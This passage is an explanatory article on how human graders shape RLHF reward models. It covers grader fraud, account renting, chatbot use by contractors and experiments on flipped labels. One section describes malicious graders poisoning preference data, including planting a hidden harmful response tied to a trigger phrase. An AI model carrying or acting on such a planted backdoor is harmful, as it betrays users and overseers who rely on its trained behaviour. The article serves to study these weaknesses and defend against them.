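# Fraudulent and Unqualified Human Graders: How They Corrupt Reward Models and How Far Screening Can Detect It

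## What does a reward model learn from human graders?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it when they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Graders, also called annotators, raters or labelers, are people paid to judge model outputs, usually as contractors. They compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

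The method depends on graders judging well. Some graders lack the expertise they claim, paste in a chatbot's judgment, work under a bought identity, or pick the worse answer on purpose. The training data contains only the graders' choices, so none of this is visible in it, and a reward model fits wrong choices the same way it fits right ones.

### From a choice to a trained model

OpenAI set the pattern for language models with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. In the simplest version of the task, the grader sees two answers and picks one. A prompt with two answers and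 a marked winner is called a preference pair, and the grader's recorded choice is its label.

OpenAI trained its reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. The model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Graders labelled nothing in this step. The method is efficient because judgments on a limited set of prompts shape behaviour on any number of others, but for the same reason a grader's mistakes can affect answers the grader never saw.

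A developer can also use the reward model only to select the best of several answers, or drop it and train the policy on the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). With DPO, wrong labels affect the policy directly.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

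P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward margin. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probability unchanged.

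Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For each pair it reduces the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2, the margin is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a grader will choose A. If the grader chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the grader chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on reward modelling, lists the same two losses, along with 0.05 and 3.05 for a margin of 3.

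The slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes with the margin, determines how hard a label pushes the model. The slope is 1 − 0.73, or 0.27, for the agreeing label, which pushes the margin up, and 0.73 for the flipped label, which pushes it down, so the wrong label pushes 2.7 times as hard as the right one. At a margin of 3 the slopes are 0.05 and 0.95, and the wrong label pushes about twenty times as hard. Early in training, when the scores are still close together, right and wrong labels push about equally. The same weight applies to DPO, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows in deriving its gradient.

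*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes this weighting as a way to emphasize undertrained cases, since the model probably has something to learn from a label that is improbable under its current scores. But a label can also be improbable because the grader got it wrong, and the formula weights both kinds of label the same way. It also has no term for who did the grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

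### Random and systematic error

Whether a label is wrong depends on the standard it is judged by, which varies with the grader's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes graders who stand in for the developer's judgment, graders who supply evidence about a fact, and graders who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. A grader who represents the public makes no mistake by preferring the blunter of two condolence letters. Graders who judge whether a drug dose is correct are supplying evidence about a fact, and Coyne writes that they typically need some form of credentials. Fraud and incompetence do the most harm on factual questions like this.

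Honest graders also disagree a good deal. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On held-out pairs, its reward models matched the human label about 72% of the time for graders whose labels were in the training data and 70% for graders whose labels were not. Individual graders are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that one person gave to very similar prompts and answers. In PRISM, a widely used dataset, the median grader's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases.

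How much such errors matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random error is a wrong label unrelated to the content of the answers, as when a grader tosses a coin. A systematic error follows a pattern in the content, as when a grader prefers fluent but false answers.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model can still learn which answers are better if graders flip a fixed share of the labels at random. Across many similar pairs in which one sort of answer is better, correct labels push up the margin between the better and worse answers' scores, and flipped labels push it down. The two effects balance where sigmoid(margin) equals the share of correct labels, so the margin settles at 1.39 with 20% of labels flipped and at 0.41 with 40% flipped. The better answers score higher until half the labels are wrong.

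Now suppose that one pair in twenty compares a fluent false answer with a plainly worded true one, and that graders choose the false answer in 70% of those pairs. These errors make up only 3.5% of all labels. But if the reward model can recognise the pattern, its margin on those pairs settles at 0.85 in favour of the false answer, and more labels from the same graders will not correct it. Real reward models share their parameters across all pairs and usually make a single pass over the data, so they will not reach exactly these values. They can still prefer the wrong answer on pairs that require expertise to judge, even when the overall error rate is low.

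### Four kinds of bad grader

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys what can go wrong with human feedback, from inattention to sabotage. It helps to sort the graders by motive.

A careless grader could judge the answers but does not take the time. Casper and colleagues note in their survey that paying per item encourages this. Much of the resulting error is random, but shortcuts such as always choosing the longer answer cause systematic error. Casper and colleagues also warn that mistakes can be correlated across graders. For instance, graders asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers with little content.

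An unqualified grader works in good faith but lacks the knowledge the task needs. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) models such workers as guessing evenly among the options when a task is too hard, which produces random error when there are two answers to choose from. This assumption looks too generous for long written answers, because a grader who cannot check the chemistry can still see which answer is longer, tidier and more confident, and will probably go by that. Casper and colleagues observe that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and can get better feedback as a result. Unqualified graders therefore typically judge easy pairs well and make systematic errors on hard ones.

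Fraudulent graders get paid by using a false identity, inventing credentials, or passing off a chatbot's answers as their own. They want the money and don't care which answer wins. If they judge for themselves, their errors resemble those of any unqualified person. If they paste in a chatbot's verdict, their labels reflect the chatbot's preferences and blind spots, and graders who use the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates two types of harmful worker, spammers who each answer at random and colluders who all give the same arbitrary answer. Graders who use the same chatbot can answer much like colluders even if they have never met.

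Malicious graders mislabel data to change how the trained model behaves, a form of poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of training data. Their errors can be few, and they choose where to make them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a grader who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, and so plants a hidden response to that phrase. The 2013 crowdsourcing model includes an evasive adversary who answers easy tasks correctly and harder ones wrongly, but has to guess on tasks beyond their skill, because a saboteur needs to know the right answer to avoid it reliably.

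### What the label leaves out

Suppose answer A states the correct dose of a medicine and is also longer and friendlier than answer B. A pharmacist picks A for the dose, a tired contractor picks it for the length, and a third person picks it because a chatbot said to. All three choices produce the same entry in the dataset, because a label records which answer the grader chose but not why. The reward model learns to favor whatever features distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones across the whole dataset. The label also shows only that the grader preferred one answer to another. Lambert's textbook stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that every answer on offer may be wrong.

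Many grading interfaces let graders record how strong their preference is, but developers usually discard this and train only on the choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested a loss function that multiplies each pair's loss by the preference strength. According to the paper, this should be more robust to annotation errors, because they are more common among slight preferences. That is plausible for errors that come from honest hesitation, but the weighting amplifies a confidently wrong label, one that a grader gives without hesitation and with a plausible reason. In the pair above, a flipped label marked as a strong preference would have a loss of 3.94 instead of 1.31.

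A second grader's label on each comparison would help, but large preference datasets often lack one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI had about 40 contractors but, because of cost, collected only one label for most comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used only pairs with at least two labels, which left a small subset of one of its datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses two datasets with more labels, MultiPref, which has four graders per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Such datasets are small, however. The four assembled in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) have between about 8,000 and 40,000 pairs each. It is unknown what data the leading laboratories hold. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with its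 full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

There is a limit to what anyone can learn from the labels without outside information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* presents a model that learns how far to trust each label, and proves that a solution that trusts every label can fit the data as well as one that trusts the reverse of every label. Telling which solution is right takes information from outside the labels.

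### Where human judgment enters in 2026

Graders now sell more than preference pairs. In mathematics and programming, developers often reward a model automatically, by comparing its result with a known answer or running its code against tests. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace how reward has moved from people judging each case toward reusable evaluators: reward models, written rubrics and language models that act as judges. They stress that the standards these evaluators apply still come from people. The trade in such standards is large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

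Much of this work consists of writing reference answers and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who do it, follows a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people spent hours on each task, writing a question a user might ask a chatbot, the ideal reply, and a detailed list of what made that reply ideal.

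*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Surge AI, another data supplier. An expert writes a prompt with a reference answer and derives 10 to 40 criteria, a second expert reviews them, and a senior reviewer settles disputes. During training, an automated judge checks each answer against the criteria, and the reward is essentially the share of required criteria that the answer meets. Training on 1,000 such prompts raised a small model's average pass rate on unseen criteria by 15.5 percentage points.

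A bad rubric also trains the policy effectively, but in the wrong direction. Mehta and colleagues imagine a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in that language. A rubric that takes the request at face value rewards beginner vocabulary lists in every answer the policy tries on that prompt. A flipped preference label is only one of many labels, whereas a mistaken criterion sets the rule for its prompt, often with no competing criterion to offset it.

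Wrong reference answers can be worse, because an automatic check rewards the error and not the correct answer. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, has the policy attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt in eight matches a wrong reference answer, that attempt gets a weight of about +2.6, and the other seven, including any correct ones, get about −0.4 each. If no attempt matches, all eight score zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A wrong reference answer therefore does damage when it contains a mistake that the policy already tends to make, which is quite likely if the supposed expert copied it from a chatbot.

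People also check the automated judges. At Surge AI, the author of a criterion grades a reference response by hand and compares the judge's verdict with their own. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks whether the judge's changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the author defined alliteration more narrowly. The procedure is good at exposing ambiguous wording, but it tests only whether the judge agrees with the author, so if the author is wrong about the subject, the judge will end up making the same mistake.

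*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) goes further by checking its rubric for rewriting search queries in two ways. The rubric must reproduce the experts' own ranking before it enters training, and its scores must also track a separate human label of how well the search turned out. Only the second check can catch an error that the experts share.

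## How do fraudulent and unqualified graders get hired?

AI laboratories usually buy human grading from suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. These suppliers recruit online in many countries. Scale does so through two sister platforms, Outlier and Remotasks.

Platforms recruit widely and quickly. In De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!* (2025), a Dutch reporter describes a LinkedIn message from an Outlier recruiter who wanted talented writers with excellent Dutch and promised they could start earning that day. Arends and Cleary, writing about South Africa, found hundreds and sometimes thousands of LinkedIn postings for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers" from another platform, Mindrift.

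Mercor checks the people it takes on. An AI voice called Melvin interviewed Katya, the former journalist in 凤凰网's feature, and asked specific questions about her CV. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. But the introductory call for her second project began 45 minutes after she signed up for it, on a Sunday evening. The task was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. This left Mercor little time to check whether she could judge such conversations well.

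Most of what the public knows about bad graders comes from journalists, who have used internal documents, anonymous interviews and undercover contact with people who sell accounts. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

### Experts without the expertise

Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, in which contractors helped train Google's AI systems, is the best-documented case. Inc. magazine reported on it in June 2025 from internal documents, and Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts the findings. The programme called for experts in relevant fields, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The label covered gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT. Scale's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt,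 Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

The accounts of how these graders got hired come from former workers. One ex-contributor told Inc. that the work often required advanced degrees that many contributors lacked. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients asked for particular degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also said that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway. Some spammers Scale caught returned by using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

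A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached a customer. Inc. did not establish that spam had reached customers. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, the magazine only asks whether workers without the required credentials had made Google's data less reliable.

Safeguards like these probably work best on gibberish, which any reviewer can spot. It takes another expert to catch incorrect information from a contributor who writes well, and the queue manager said Remotasks did not have enough people to track down even the contributors who submitted garbage.

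Graders can also end up with unsuitable work without deceiving anyone, when the company changes their tasks after hiring them. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a September 2025 Guardian report on the raters of Google's AI products. One of them, a "generalist rater" named Sawyer, started in March 2024 by checking Gemini's summaries of meeting notes and chats. Over time her job became flagging violent and sexually explicit material, which neither the job title nor the description had mentioned. She had to complete dozens of these tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

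Sawyer complained about distress and lack of warning, not about lacking knowledge. Still, a generalist with ten minutes has little chance of checking a medical or legal claim, and she commits no fraud if she guesses. Fortune (2023) had earlier reported that contractors who rated Bard, Gemini's forerunner, were overworked and underpaid. Google replied that it used rigorous testing, training and feedback processes and did not rely on raters alone to improve the system.

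### Bought and rented accounts

A supplier can vet a grader carefully and still receive someone else's work, because someone else may take over the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by two reporters on a 2024–2025 fellowship, describes the trade in these accounts. To join a platform, a worker submits a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Once the platform has verified the account, sellers advertise it as "ready to task".

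The reporters used a Spanish alias to join a WhatsApp group that traded in such accounts. Felix, a man with a Kenyan phone number, asked for the alias's address and phone number so that he could open an Outlier account as a resident of Spain. He connected through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is much harder for platforms to recognise than a commercial VPN, whose internet addresses are well known. Outlier sent a confirmation message to the Spanish phone and then asked for a photo ID, at which point the reporters broke off contact. Felix told them that he prepared ten false accounts a day for work, a figure supported only by his word.

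The reporters tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller, called Rehan, asked for $70, then $30 for a "fraud extension", then another $50. The reporters paid $100 and got nothing. Some of the trade is a scam on would-be graders, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of working accounts.

The evidence for account rental looks stronger than Felix's boast, although it too came from people who were looking for work. The reporters, using a Romanian alias, offered 40% of an account's earnings to a "tasker", a person who does the work on someone else's account. They spoke to six people from Kenya, and every tasker among them said that residential proxies got them past the platform's location checks. One of them, Victor, offered maths, chemistry and biology, and showed a Canadian account that he said he had worked on the week before. Its owner paid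 him half. Another, Jonathan, provided images showing dates, project names and the address of an Italian proxy.

The platform has checked someone else's credentials while a tasker does the grading, so the credentials on file don't indicate the quality of the labels. Taskers may still be good graders. Victor said that success depended on quality, because poor work leads to suspensions, and he may well know chemistry.

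Outlier catches some of this fraud. Mugo, who said he managed a team of taskers for maths, physics and chemistry accounts, complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out why. AlgorithmWatch doubted his separate claim to be a project coordinator at Remotasks, because the platform had left Kenya by then. If he was right about the 40 accounts, one operator controlled what looked like 40 separate graders, which would defeat a check that relies on majority votes. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

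AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that the company also uses other safeguards, including real-time behavioural signals, and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

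In late 2025, reporters found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to Business Insider's *AI training is booming*. Business Insider reports elsewhere that sellers offered accounts at Outlier, Mercor and Surge AI. After the reporters flagged the trade, Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content and said it was still investigating. The leading training companies ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it, but internal documents show that Scale has fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years.

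Companies can also ban workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, among the many working documents Scale had left open to anyone with the link, that marked some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". A contractor's removal therefore doesn't prove that they cheated.

### Stolen identities and favouritism

Workers can also use stolen identities for their accounts. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports, citing multiple sources, that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to pass identity checks and work for the company. The employees' suspicion was about who did the work, not its quality.

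Workers are known to have used false identities and stand-ins to get other remote jobs. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) warned that North Korea has placed thousands of state-controlled IT workers in western companies. Some use stolen identities, and some pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through job interviews or verify a false identity for them. Others pay someone to give fingerprints in their place or to keep a work computer connected from an American home. The notice covers IT staff in general and does not mention graders, but a live video interview, a common way to check a contractor, would not stop a worker with a paid stand-in. According to the FBI, these workers aim to earn money for the North Korean government, so any who took grading jobs would be fraudulent graders rather than saboteurs.

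In the other Mercor case in Forbes, which involved no false names, former employees said the manager of the company's Anthropic account had signed up his father and brother as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Someone reported him in late December 2025, after it emerged that Mercor had paid contractors more than it had billed Anthropic on several projects. Mercor fired him. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company had recovered the money and the affair had cost customers nothing. The former manager and Anthropic both declined to comment.

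Forbes described a payment fraud, which need not affect the data. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, published a month later, describes hiring that could affect it. A former employee said that the project required PhD-level computer science expertise, and that the manager had his father do most of it because his father was the only such expert he knew. If the account is true, one man, who may have been competent, did most of a project that a customer would expect to draw on many experts, and his son was responsible for the project. Hagberg said that Mercor's founders did not know about the bonus practice, but the former employee called it an open secret that went on for most of 2025.

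### Chatbot use and sabotage

Graders with real names and qualifications can still hand the work to a chatbot. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that suppliers had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for doing this. Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors. The documents show that contractors must not use AI for the work, that reviewers watch for those who do, and that the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

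The evidence for the dismissals comes from contractors' own accounts. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs over AI use, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had "just needed a little boost" and took no joy in the job.

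Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company did not dispute that contractors use language models to complete projects, but it told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit this, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has used AI.

A weaker source suggests that the people who police this practice may have done it themselves. On a discussion forum, Infrapink quotes an article in which a worker, under the pseudonym Bob, says that he secretly used AI for his tasks at Outlier, which then promoted him to a job catching others who did the same. He recalled that managers wavered between tolerating some AI use and banning it outright. Another trainer, Alice, feels no guilt about using ChatGPT and says that only the sloppiest users get caught. Both accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and Alice cannot know how many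 careful users the companies have caught. Still, Bob's story shows how a supplier that promotes its most productive graders might end up with reviewers whose output came from a chatbot.

There is even less evidence of sabotage. A fourth contractor, who had worked on training models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to harm the models, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and doubted that their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

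This account comes from one anonymous person, with no supporting documents and no named employer who could respond to it. It describes two behaviours with different effects. Choosing answers at random adds only random error, while choosing the worst answer does the most harm in the subjects the saboteur understands best, where a supplier is also most likely to trust them.

### Why the work attracts cheating

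*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives a pay range from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States. These figures are several years old and include simpler tasks, but the gap explains why people pay for western accounts. The account that Rehan offered paid $35 an hour. A tasker who kept 40% would earn $14 an hour, many times the Kenyan rate, and the owner would collect the other $21 for lending their name. Rehan eventually demanded $150, which would take under five hours to earn back at $35 an hour. The platform pays its normal rate and may not notice the arrangement.

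Excluding whole countries can add to the same market. Remotasks shut down in Kenya in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be why so many of the taskers it met were Kenyan, since they knew the work but could no longer get it under their own names. In an AFP report reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*, Kenyan data labellers say Remotasks suddenly cut off their access without paying what it owed them. Its parent company said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks.

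Workers also have a financial reason to invent credentials. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), a small exploratory survey of 30 Latin American annotators, describes a market split between badly paid work and higher-skilled tasks that not everyone can reach. Where the better work requires a degree and nobody verifies it, as the former queue manager said of Remotasks, workers can raise their pay simply by claiming to have one.

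Graders gain the most from using a chatbot when they are paid per task. Suppose a platform pays $5 to compare two long answers, and an honest comparison takes twenty minutes, so an honest grader earns $15 an hour. Pasting the answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict might take two minutes, which would raise the rate to $150 an hour as long as tasks are available and the grader isn't caught. Hourly pay removes most of this gain, but a ten-minute limit on each task restores some of the incentive to use a chatbot, especially for a grader who finds the question hard.

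Unpaid time makes the shortcut more tempting. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate that about 34% of the time people spend working on one platform is unpaid. At that rate, a nominal $15 an hour works out to about $10. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, which draws on internal correspondence and interviews with five current and former workers, Scale contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and shrinking workloads. CWA, an American trade union, argues in a report on data workers in the United States that poor conditions extend beyond poor countries.

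The work can also end without warning. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she began, and some days later a manager told everyone that it was over. She had been saving for the rent on a flat, and when the second project came, she worked until she could no longer stay awake. This was an honest response to insecurity, but exhaustion makes careful judgment harder. An Outlier worker in India, who compared pairs of AI answers for about five hours a day, told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended their account for a policy breach and never paid the $20 to $30 due. Outlier did not answer specific questions about such complaints. The threat of losing a job is the usual deterrent against cheating, but it has little force when honest graders expect to lose theirs at any moment.

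Suppliers have mixed incentives. A supplier that sells bad data may lose a customer, but it also has to deliver on time, and each grader it rejects makes that harder. A former Bulba contributor told Inc. that Scale "hired everybody who could breathe". A laboratory that relies on its supplier's assurances may not hear of the problems, because the supplier has a commercial reason not to disclose them. Two of Forbes's sources said that Anthropic was unaware of the fraud on its own account.

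### How much of the training data is affected?

No one has published the share of fraudulent labels in a leading laboratory's training data. The best-known estimate of chatbot use is old and comes from a different kind of work. In 2023, researchers examined 46 text summaries that 44 workers had written on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A classifier put 15 of the summaries at a 98% or higher probability of coming from ChatGPT, and 21 at 50% or higher. These results are the source of the frequently repeated estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model. The researchers also tracked keystrokes and found copying and pasting in 41 of the 46 summaries.

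That range comes from a task well suited to chatbots, since summarising is tedious for people and easy for a language model. The sample was tiny, and the workers were not specialists under contracts that forbid AI. Chatbots have since become far better at expert questions, so they are more useful to graders who lack the expertise a task requires. However, suppliers now look for chatbot use and dismiss people over it. The 2023 figure therefore doesn't show whether the share of graders using chatbots is higher or lower today, and the newer evidence, such as the contractor's remark about "tons" of people, doesn't include a count.

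The other figures in these reports count groups, accounts or people, and none can be converted into a share of labels. An advertised account may never reach its buyer, as the reporters who paid Rehan discovered, while a trusted grader with a chatbot may supply thousands of labels. What happens to a dismissed grader's earlier work also matters. In the statement 404 Media published, Mercor said it removes the expert from the project but did not mention the labels the expert had already submitted.

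None of these reports traces a fault in a model to such labels, either. Landymore wonders whether spam from the Bulba programme might help explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but offers no evidence. To establish a link, Google would need to identify the suspect labels, train a second reward model without them, and see whether the fault disappeared.

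## How much do wrong labels damage a reward model?

The damage depends on whether the errors are random and on how you measure it. Randomly flipped labels barely change a reward model's pairwise accuracy (the share of held-out pairs on which it agrees with the human label) until about a third of the labels are wrong. Other measures worsen at much lower error rates.

### Why random errors look harmless

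Suppose that graders would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and that a share e of all labels then flips at random. A label in favour of A can now arise in two ways. Either the grader chose A and the label stayed as it was, or the grader chose B and the label flipped. The share of labels for A becomes

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, p′ is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The Bradley-Terry margin is the log-odds of this share, log(p′ / (1 − p′)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Answer A still comes out ahead, and rearranging the formula shows why:

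p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies every preference rate's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2e. With unlimited data, the better answer therefore still ranks higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

Real datasets are limited in size, and a weaker preference takes more labels to detect. For two answers of similar quality, a label error rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1 / (1 − 2e)².

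| Labels flipped | Share of labels for A (p = 0.9) | Margin | Labels needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100× |

A developer with plenty of data can tolerate random error in 10% or 20% of labels, but can hardly tolerate 40%. None of this applies to systematic error, which can move p itself to the wrong side of one half.

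Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. At 30%, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. As the formula predicts, the models' probabilities clustered around 0.5 without reversing.

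Those percentages understate the damage, though, because random guessing already scores 50%. A reward model that scores 70% on clean labels and keeps 90% of that accuracy scores 63%, losing 7 of its 20 points above chance. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the HH-RLHF dataset kept only 78.9% of its accuracy, which would leave it at 55% if it had started at 70%. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7%, but its developer had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so that earlier training may have covered many of the same preferences.

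*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones instead of flipping them. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were arbitrary, and to 0.532 when all of them were. An arbitrary label is correct about half the time, so when half the labels were arbitrary, roughly a quarter of all labels were wrong. Accuracy on safety comparisons was still 0.878 at that level, probably because the better answer tends to be obvious.

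### What accuracy misses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the damage in more ways, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). To separate the effect of the labels from luck, Wu trained the smaller model five times in each condition and the larger one three times, with different random seeds. Wu then tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

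The smaller network's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%. The average reward margin shrank much faster. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for the smaller network and 32.6% for the larger.

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at corruption rates that halve the margin. That is fair for the smaller network at 16% corruption but less so at 30%, where accuracy falls by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the 17.4-point gap between the clean model and one trained on pure noise.

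A halved margin is also less harmful than it sounds. By the formula above, the margin for a pair with p = 0.9 halves when about 19% of labels flip, but the better answer still scores higher. If every score shrinks by the same factor, the effect on reinforcement learning resembles a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a training method that rescales rewards would cancel that effect. The harm comes when noise also changes which answers score higher.

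A reward model trained with 10% of its labels flipped disagreed with the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs, although its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. That implies that about 6.1% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Two models trained on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels don't explain all of the disagreement. But the disagreement rose to 20.4% when 30% of labels were flipped.

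The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30%. Wu's headline comparison, from 0.16 to 0.39, mixes two statistics, because 0.39 is a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores. It comes from the model trained with half its labels flipped. A preference for length is still strange in that model, since labels that are half wrong contain no information about length or anything else. The preference presumably came from the network itself and not from the graders.

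Most surprisingly, Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both networks. The smaller network disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips, compared with 23% after the large-margin flips and 44% after half the labels were flipped at random.

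This result matters because unqualified graders probably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. It is unclear why errors on these pairs do more harm. Wu suggests that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs. Yet in the Bradley-Terry loss, a flipped label produces the largest gradient where the model is most confident, which would make errors on clear pairs more harmful. The result comes from one dataset at one corruption rate, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

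### Picking the best of many answers

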